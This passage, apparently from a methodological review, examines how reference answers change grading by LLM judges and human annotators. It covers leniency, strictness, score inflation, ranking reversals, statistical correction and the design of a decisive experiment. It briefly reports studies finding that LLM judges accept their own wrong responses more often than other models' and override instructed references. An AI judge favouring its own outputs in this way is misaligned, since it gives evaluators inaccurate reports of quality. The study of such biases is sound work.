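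Some judges, however, accepted responses that contradicted the faulty reference. Most of these verdicts resulted from reasoning mistakes, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed, but sometimes the judge identified the error in the reference and graded the response correctly.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that language-model judges often override a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. Some replacements were plausible and others were random. For example, the random reference for a question about a goalkeeper could be the name of someone who had never played football. The judges were supposed to follow the reference even if it was false.

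GPT-4o graded 98.5% of the responses to a set of science questions as instructed when given the original references, but 49.8% when given random false ones. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference.

Each question had two responses, one that matched the false reference and one that gave the true answer. A judge that followed the reference perfectly would score 100%, one that rejected both responses would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and graded by the truth would score 0%. GPT-4o's result is what one would expect if it mostly rejected both, and Lee and colleagues did find the largest drop for responses that matched the false reference. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must have accepted the true answer at least 28% of the time, against its instructions.

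The researchers treat overriding the reference as a failure, which makes sense if the reference is newer than the judge's knowledge. If the reference is wrong, however, overriding it protects the score. GPT-5 would have rejected almost every true answer in this test because they contradicted the reference.

The two studies are consistent if judges rely on the reference mainly where their own knowledge is weak. The financial questions in *No Free Labels* were hard, and judges usually followed the edited references. Lee and colleagues' judges were more likely to override references on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, where a model's knowledge is probably weaker. When the false reference was the judge's own answer, the drop almost disappeared.

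Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced the problem but did not remove it. On the science questions with random replacements, they cut GPT-4o's drop from 49 to 34 percentage points. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, because the reasoning relied more on what the model had learned in training.

### Judges that become too strict

A language-model judge can score responses lower than people do, even when both have the correct reference answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, the judge had the official answers and graded 62.1% of GPT-4o's responses as correct, while people with the same answers accepted 72.0%. The judge rejected 15% of the responses that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. The paper attributes the difference to the judge's stricter standard, for example toward responses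 that were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts with labels that the researchers had checked. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge rejected a correct response. It rejected "1776" where the reference gave the full date, 4 July 1776, and "114,000" where the reference was 114,194. A stricter organiser might also reject some of these responses. The incomplete references that Feng and colleagues studied also led to correct responses being rejected.

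If a judge is too generous without the reference and too strict with it, the score shift is larger than the inflation. For example, if the true accuracy were 70% and the judge graded 80% of responses as correct without the reference and 60% with it, the shift would be 20 points but the inflation only 10. In the solar-cell study, the inflation was larger than the shift.

A judge is more likely to be too strict when a question has more than one acceptable answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges looked for errors in 500 pairs of answers. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. The last score was high partly because the correct answers repeated the reference, which gave the judges little reason to reject them.

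The reference instead led the judge to mark more error-free sentences as wrong on 310 summaries, a task where many different texts can be equally good. The increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, so it may have been due to chance. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than for the harm.

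### From language models to people

The link between being able to solve a problem and being able to grade answers to it should hold for people too. Like language models grading without a reference answer, the people in Wen and colleagues' experiments accepted many wrong outputs when they could not check them properly.

People may handle a faulty reference in a similar way. An accountant who knows a rule might overrule an answer key that gets it wrong, while someone who doesn't know the rule would have little reason to doubt the key. The experiments with false references do not test this on people, who, unlike language models, may fear losing pay if they contradict the key.

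The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to human annotators. Qwen3-8B's shift of almost 30 points reflects how poorly that model judged numerical answers without a reference answer. An annotator with a calculator and enough time might not need one, and a tired annotator might do worse than the model.

Human annotators can also look up an answer or ask a colleague. Krumdick and colleagues let their experts use any outside source except chatbots, whereas the model judges had only the prompt and what they had learned in training. If an unaided judge can't answer a question correctly, running it five times may produce the same error five times.

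LLM judges often grade their own responses, so some of their leniency has no obvious human counterpart. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own wrong responses more often than those of other models, and that the difference was particularly large without a human-written reference. Findings differ on whether references solve this problem. *Reference-Guided Verdict* reports no significant self-preference once judges had references, while Zhou and colleagues found that extra information did not reduce self-preference. Human annotators have not written the responses they grade, so removing a reference may inflate their scores less than those of LLM judges.

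Zhou and colleagues also tested people directly, using Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images. They compared individual graders with the average verdict of five people. Both people and models agreed more closely with that average when they had extra information, including reference answers, grading guidelines and image descriptions, but people improved less than models did.

For the models, the reference answer was the most useful of the three and raised the correlation by more than 0.20. The full improvement of more than 0.35 is harder to interpret because the researchers say they derived guidelines from the human ratings of the same questions, which could have partly revealed to the graders which verdicts to give.

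The human result shows that extra information can help people agree on which of two responses is better. It doesn't show whether that information would lead them to pass fewer responses, because graders who compare pairs can become more accurate without becoming stricter.

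## What the shift does to reported accuracy and model rankings

Researchers usually report a model's accuracy as the share of its responses that graders marked correct. Grading errors can raise or lower this share, and the size and direction of the change depend partly on how good the model is.

### From grading errors to a reported score

Let *t* be the model's true accuracy, *q*₁ the annotators' sensitivity and *q*₀ their specificity. Annotators pass a share *q*₁ of the correct responses and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the wrong ones, so the share they are expected to grade as correct is

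*p* = *q*₁*t* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *t*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to LLM judges, but the formula holds for any grader who marks responses only as right or wrong.

In a hypothetical example, annotators pass 95% of correct responses whether or not they have the reference answer. They catch 60% of wrong responses without it and 90% with it.

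| | True accuracy | Score without the reference | Score with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| Gap | 40 points | 22 points | 34 points |

Annotators without the reference pass 47.5 of the weaker model's 50 correct responses and 20 of its 50 wrong ones, giving it a score of 67.5%. The weaker model gains more from their leniency because more of its responses are wrong. Each extra point of true accuracy raises the score by only *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 points, which is 0.55 without the reference and 0.85 with it. The true gap of 40 points therefore shrinks to 22 points without the reference and 34 with it.

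The score shift is 0.30 × (1 − *t*), or 15 points for the weaker model and 3 for the stronger one. Relative to the scores with the reference, these are increases of 29% and 3.5%. The Fudan experiment used stars, but if it had used right-or-wrong verdicts, the same annotators would produce its 9.79% increase for a model that is right about 76% of the time. The two average scores don't reveal which kind of error changed. Suppose the reference doesn't help annotators catch wrong responses and instead leads them to reject 35% of the correct ones, up from 5%. The weaker model would again score 67.5% without the reference and 52.5% with it. The second score is closer to the true 50%, but the share of responses graded correctly has fallen from 77.5% to 62.5%.

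The reverse can happen with a good model. In the table, the stronger model's unaided score is almost exactly right, while its score with the reference is 3.5 points too low. Out of 100 responses, annotators without the reference pass 4 wrong ones and reject 4.5 correct ones, so the errors nearly cancel out. With the reference, they pass only 1 wrong response but still reject 4.5 correct ones. They grade more responses correctly (94.5% instead of 91.5%), but the model's average score is less accurate because the remaining errors are mostly in one direction.

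According to Lee and colleagues, the two kinds of error balance when a model's true accuracy is (1 − *q*₀) / (2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁). The score is too high below this point and too low above it. With the values assumed here, the errors balance at 89% without the reference and 67% with it. If a model is right more than 83% of the time but not always, its average score is closer to its true accuracy without the reference than with it. The third premise, which concerns average scores, can therefore be false even when a correct reference improves the individual grades.

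### When a worse model ranks higher

If annotators treat every model's responses alike, grading errors do not change the expected order of the models as long as *q*₀ + *q*₁ is greater than 1, but they make small differences harder to detect. When two models are each right about half the time and grading errors shrink the gap between them to 55% of its true size, organisers need almost three times as many questions to detect it with the same confidence. When annotators have the reference, organisers need about 1.4 times as many.

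*GAUGE* (2026) compared language-model judges' ratings of software agents on retail and airline tasks with the share of tasks each agent verifiably completed. The ratings and completion rates ranked the agents similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. However, among 87 pairs of agents whose completion rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judges rated the worse agent higher about 31% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11.6% to 50%, so the judges may have been fairly good at these close comparisons or no better than chance.

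The expected scores reverse only if annotators accept one model's errors more often than another's. This is plausible because some models make more persuasive errors. In the next example, annotators again pass 95% of correct responses, but model B's mistakes are much more convincing than model A's.

| | True accuracy | Wrong responses accepted without the reference | Score without the reference | Score if annotators with the reference accept 10% of wrong responses |
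|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 75.5% | 69.5% |
| Model B | 65% | 70% | 86.25% | 65.25% |

Model B is 5 points worse than model A but scores almost 11 points higher without the reference. A smaller difference in how often annotators accept the two models' wrong responses would still reverse the order. If they accepted 30% of A's, B would overtake A once they accepted more than 39% of B's.

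The scores in *Judging the Judges* contain a real reversal. Humans and language models graded nine models' answers to the same 400 trivia questions, all using reference answers. Llama 3 8B, one of the weaker judges, was very lenient. The table compares its scores with the human ones for four of the nine models. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the smallest share of wrong answers the judge could have accepted, assuming it accepted every correct one.

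| Model answering the questions | Score from humans | Score from Llama 3 8B | Wrong answers accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 56.0% | 73.25% | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 56.5% | 82.75% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, base version | 71.75% | 81.75% | 35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 97.25% | 68% |

The human graders put Mistral 7B 15 points ahead of the 13B chat model, and the judge put it 1 point behind. The judge was especially lenient with the chat model's answers, possibly because they were unusually wordy (only 0.25% of them matched a reference exactly), but the paper does not establish the cause. The gap between the best and worst of the nine models also shrank, from 35.5 points to 24.

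A scoring method can rank models accurately even when its scores are inaccurate. The researchers also tried a simple program that accepts an answer if it contains one of the reference answers word for word. It scored every model between 10 and 22 points too low. Because all the scores fell, nearly all the models kept their places, and the program's ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the human one.

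Unequal grading errors can also make a gap look too large. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a human and an LLM judge rated decompiled code, which is source code reconstructed from a compiled program, before and after a language model tidied it up. Both usually preferred the tidied version, but the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. Almost all of the disagreement was over the untidied code. There was only one human rater and 20 pairs, which is too little data to establish whether the human or the judge was wrong.

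### Small shifts and strong models

For a strong model, a small score shift is very weak evidence that annotators can manage without a reference answer. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and annotators catch 30% of its errors without the reference and 90% with it. If they also reject 5% of correct responses in both cases, the scores are 93.75% and 90.75%. The shift is only 3 points, although annotators without the reference accept 70% of the errors. Their score is slightly below the model's true accuracy because they reject more correct responses than they accept wrong ones.

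GPT-4 Turbo's result in the trivia test is a real example. The judge's score was less than 6 points too high, the smallest excess for any of the nine models. But the human graders had marked only 34 of its 400 answers wrong, so the judge must have marked at least 23 of those 34 correct.

These missed errors make it harder for organisers to tell whether a new model is better than the last one. If the new model halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the unaided score rises by only 0.6 points, from 93.75% to about 94.4%, while the score with the reference would rise by 2.1 points. Most evaluations are too small to distinguish a 0.6-point difference from chance.

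Developers may also want to study the responses that annotators rejected. Unaided annotators would reject about 62 of 1,000 responses from the model that is right 95% of the time, but only 15 of those 62 would be wrong. They would pass the other 35 wrong responses. With the reference, they would reject about 92, including 45 of the 50 wrong ones.

### Why agreement cannot reveal shared leniency

Organisers often check grading quality by measuring how well annotators agree. This tests reliability, but annotators can agree closely and all be too lenient.

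Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.892 for their onsite annotators, but this figure measures agreement among annotators rather than validity. They took the average of several annotators' scores as the truth and counted a score as correct if it was less than one standard deviation from that average. If every annotator gave one star too many, the average would also rise by one star, so each score would be just as far from it and the measured accuracy would not change.

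Under this measure, an annotator who notices an error that others miss can count as inaccurate. Suppose a wrong response gets three stars from two annotators and one star from a third, who spotted the mistake. The average is 2.33 and the standard deviation about 0.94. The two scores of three are 0.67 from the average, within one standard deviation, and count as accurate. The score of one is the only correct score, but it is 1.33 from the average and counts as inaccurate.

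Zhang and colleagues also measured consistency by repeating about 2% of the tasks and checking whether each annotator gave the same answer. This catches people who click at random, but not someone who gives everything three stars, because their answers would be perfectly consistent.

Agreement with a trusted grader is more informative, but the agreement rate can still hide a large bias. Suppose that 60 of 100 responses are correct. One grader passes all 60 and also 20 of the wrong ones. Another rejects 10 correct responses and passes 10 wrong ones. Both grade 80 responses correctly, but the first reports an accuracy of 80% and the second 60%.

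*Judging the Judges* found that judges with high percentage agreement could still give scores 10 to 20 points away from the human ones. On average, Llama 3 8B agreed with the humans on well over 80% of the answers, but its scores were 13 points too high. The gap between two scores can't exceed the share of answers on which the judges disagree, so 95% agreement guarantees that a score is within 5 points of the trusted one. That may still be too imprecise to rank strong models that differ by only a point or two.

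The paper recommends Scott's pi, which corrects agreement for chance. Pi separated good judges from poor ones more clearly, and judges with a pi above 0.80 gave scores within about 5 points of the human ones. But pi still measures agreement. In the example with 100 responses, it differs little between the lenient grader (0.52) and the balanced one (0.58), although their reported accuracies are 20 points apart. Reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately would immediately show the difference between the two graders.

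Annotators can agree equally well in two conditions and still give different grades. Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar agreement for single ratings and pairwise comparisons, but only about a quarter of the items with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other. Likewise, annotators with and without reference answers could reach the same kappa while passing different responses.

Adding more annotators does not solve the problem either. If three people independently accept 40% of wrong responses, a majority vote accepts 35%. If each accepts 70%, the majority accepts 78%. For LLM judges, *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that some uncertainty about the true ranking remains however many judges one averages, and compares the problem to evaluating a medical test without a perfect standard. An unaided score of 67.5% could come from perfect graders and a model that is right 67.5%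 of the time, or from lenient graders and a model that is right half the time. To tell these apart, someone has to find out which responses are correct.

### Correcting the score

Organisers who know the annotators' error rates can solve the formula for true accuracy:

*t* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where a test's false positives and false negatives distort estimates of how many people have a disease. For the weaker model in the first example, applying the correction to the unaided score gives (0.675 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.275 / 0.55 = 0.50, the true accuracy.

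The correction requires *q*₀ + *q*₁ to be greater than 1, meaning that annotators pass correct responses more often than wrong ones. If they pass both equally often, the score contains no information about accuracy and the correction's denominator is zero. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small mistakes in the estimated error rates produce large mistakes in the corrected accuracy.

To estimate the error rates, organisers verify whether a subset of the responses is correct and compare the results with the annotators' grades. Suppose they verify 200 responses and find 100 correct and 100 wrong. If the annotators passed 95 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones, *q*₁ is 0.95 and *q*₀ is 0.60.

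These estimates are uncertain. If annotators graded another 1,000 responses without the reference and passed 67.5% of them, the corrected accuracy would be 50% with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, according to the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. If they graded with the reference at the error rates assumed earlier, the margin would be about 6 points. Reference answers are therefore still useful when scores are corrected, because better grading makes the corrected score more precise.

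If organisers chose the 200 verified responses at random, they could also ignore the annotators and report the accuracy of those responses alone. The margin of error would be about 7 points, smaller than that of the corrected unaided score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the general trade-off between a small verified set, which gives an imprecise estimate, and a large set of machine grades, which gives a biased one. Lee and colleagues found that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than using the verified labels alone. Of the seven LLM judges they tested, none was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of responses, and one was good enough on an easier set of comparisons.

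The annotators' error rates must also be the same in the verified subset as in the rest of the evaluation, but the accuracy of the responses can differ. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the correction remained unbiased when accuracy was 50% in the test set and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the verified subset. Organisers can therefore verify more wrong responses if they need a better estimate of specificity. But they can't measure specificity on obvious mistakes and apply it to persuasive ones.

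For this reason, error rates measured on one model may be wrong for another. In the example of models A and B, the average specificity is 0.50. Correcting both scores with that average would give accuracies of 57% for A and 81% for B, which would keep B, the less accurate model, ahead and more than double its lead. Correcting with each model's own specificity gives the true values of 70% and 65%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about LLM judges, warning that comparisons between models are more fragile than estimates for a single model. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) can allow for different error rates in different parts of an evaluation, but this also requires enough verified responses in each part.

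The effect on rankings depends on how much verified data there is. Lee and colleagues compared a judge model's rankings of six models on Chatbot Arena with the ranking from users' votes, over 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never matched the users' ranking exactly, while the corrected scores matched it 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, whose raw scores were already good, the correction reduced exact matches from 86% to 46% when 10% of the data was available for estimating error rates, but increased them from 61% to 75% when 40% was available.

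The correction also depends on the verified labels being right. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, if the people who supply the labels make mistakes, the estimated error rates measure agreement with those people rather than with the truth. In the extreme case, the verifiers accept the same wrong responses as the annotators. The annotators' specificity then looks perfect, and the correction leaves their inflated score unchanged. Analysts can adjust for the verifiers' errors if the rates of those errors are known and the verifiers and annotators don't tend to be wrong about the same responses. Persuasive errors make the second condition doubtful, because a wrong response that convinces a careful annotator will often convince a verifier too.

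Correcting scores of one, two or three stars requires six error rates instead of two, because organisers have to know how often a response that deserves each score receives each of the others. Lee and colleagues describe how to extend the correction in this way and advise merging rare categories if there are too few verified examples.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have annotators grade the same responses without a reference, with a verified reference, and with a faulty one. The organisers would randomly assign annotators and responses to the three conditions, and no annotator would grade the same question twice.

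They would also have to establish which responses are correct without relying on the annotators' grades or the references the annotators saw. For mathematics, two specialists could solve each problem separately and settle any disagreement before looking at the responses. For code, they could run a large set of tests and inspect the programs that pass. For factual questions, they could check primary sources and list every acceptable answer.

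The experiment should include plenty of wrong responses, because only these can be used to measure specificity. A random sample of 300 responses from a model that is right 95% of the time would contain only about 15 wrong ones. A better sample would have 50 correct and 50 wrong responses in each of factual questions, coding and mathematics. Suppose each response is graded once in each condition, and annotators catch 60% of the wrong responses without a reference and 90% with a verified one. The difference for one type of task would then have a standard error of about 8 points. That is precise enough to detect a difference of 30 points but not one of 10, so organisers who expect a smaller effect would need more responses.

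The faulty references should contain realistic mistakes, and some of the wrong responses should repeat those mistakes. Otherwise the experiment would measure only how often a faulty reference leads annotators to reject correct responses. The faulty references would also have to be rare, because an annotator who saw one every few minutes would stop trusting all the references, and the results would then be a poor guide to ordinary grading. If one reference in ten were faulty, the organisers would need nine grades with a verified reference for each grade with a faulty one. The organisers should not tie pay to agreement with the reference or with other annotators.

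The results should give false acceptances and false rejections separately for each type of task, because an average over all tasks could hide a benefit in mathematics that is offset by a loss in coding. If verified references increase specificity and leave sensitivity unchanged, the unaided annotators were missing errors. If sensitivity falls even with verified references, annotators are probably rejecting correct responses that are worded differently from the reference.

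The faulty condition would also show how accurate an answer key must be to be worth using. Suppose that annotators who see a faulty reference reject 80% of responses, right or wrong, and otherwise have the error rates assumed at the start. For a model that is right half the time, references would increase the share of correct grades as long as fewer than about 35% of the references were faulty. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the limit would be about 4%, because most of the responses graded against a faulty reference would be correct. That is just above the 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated for their own questions.
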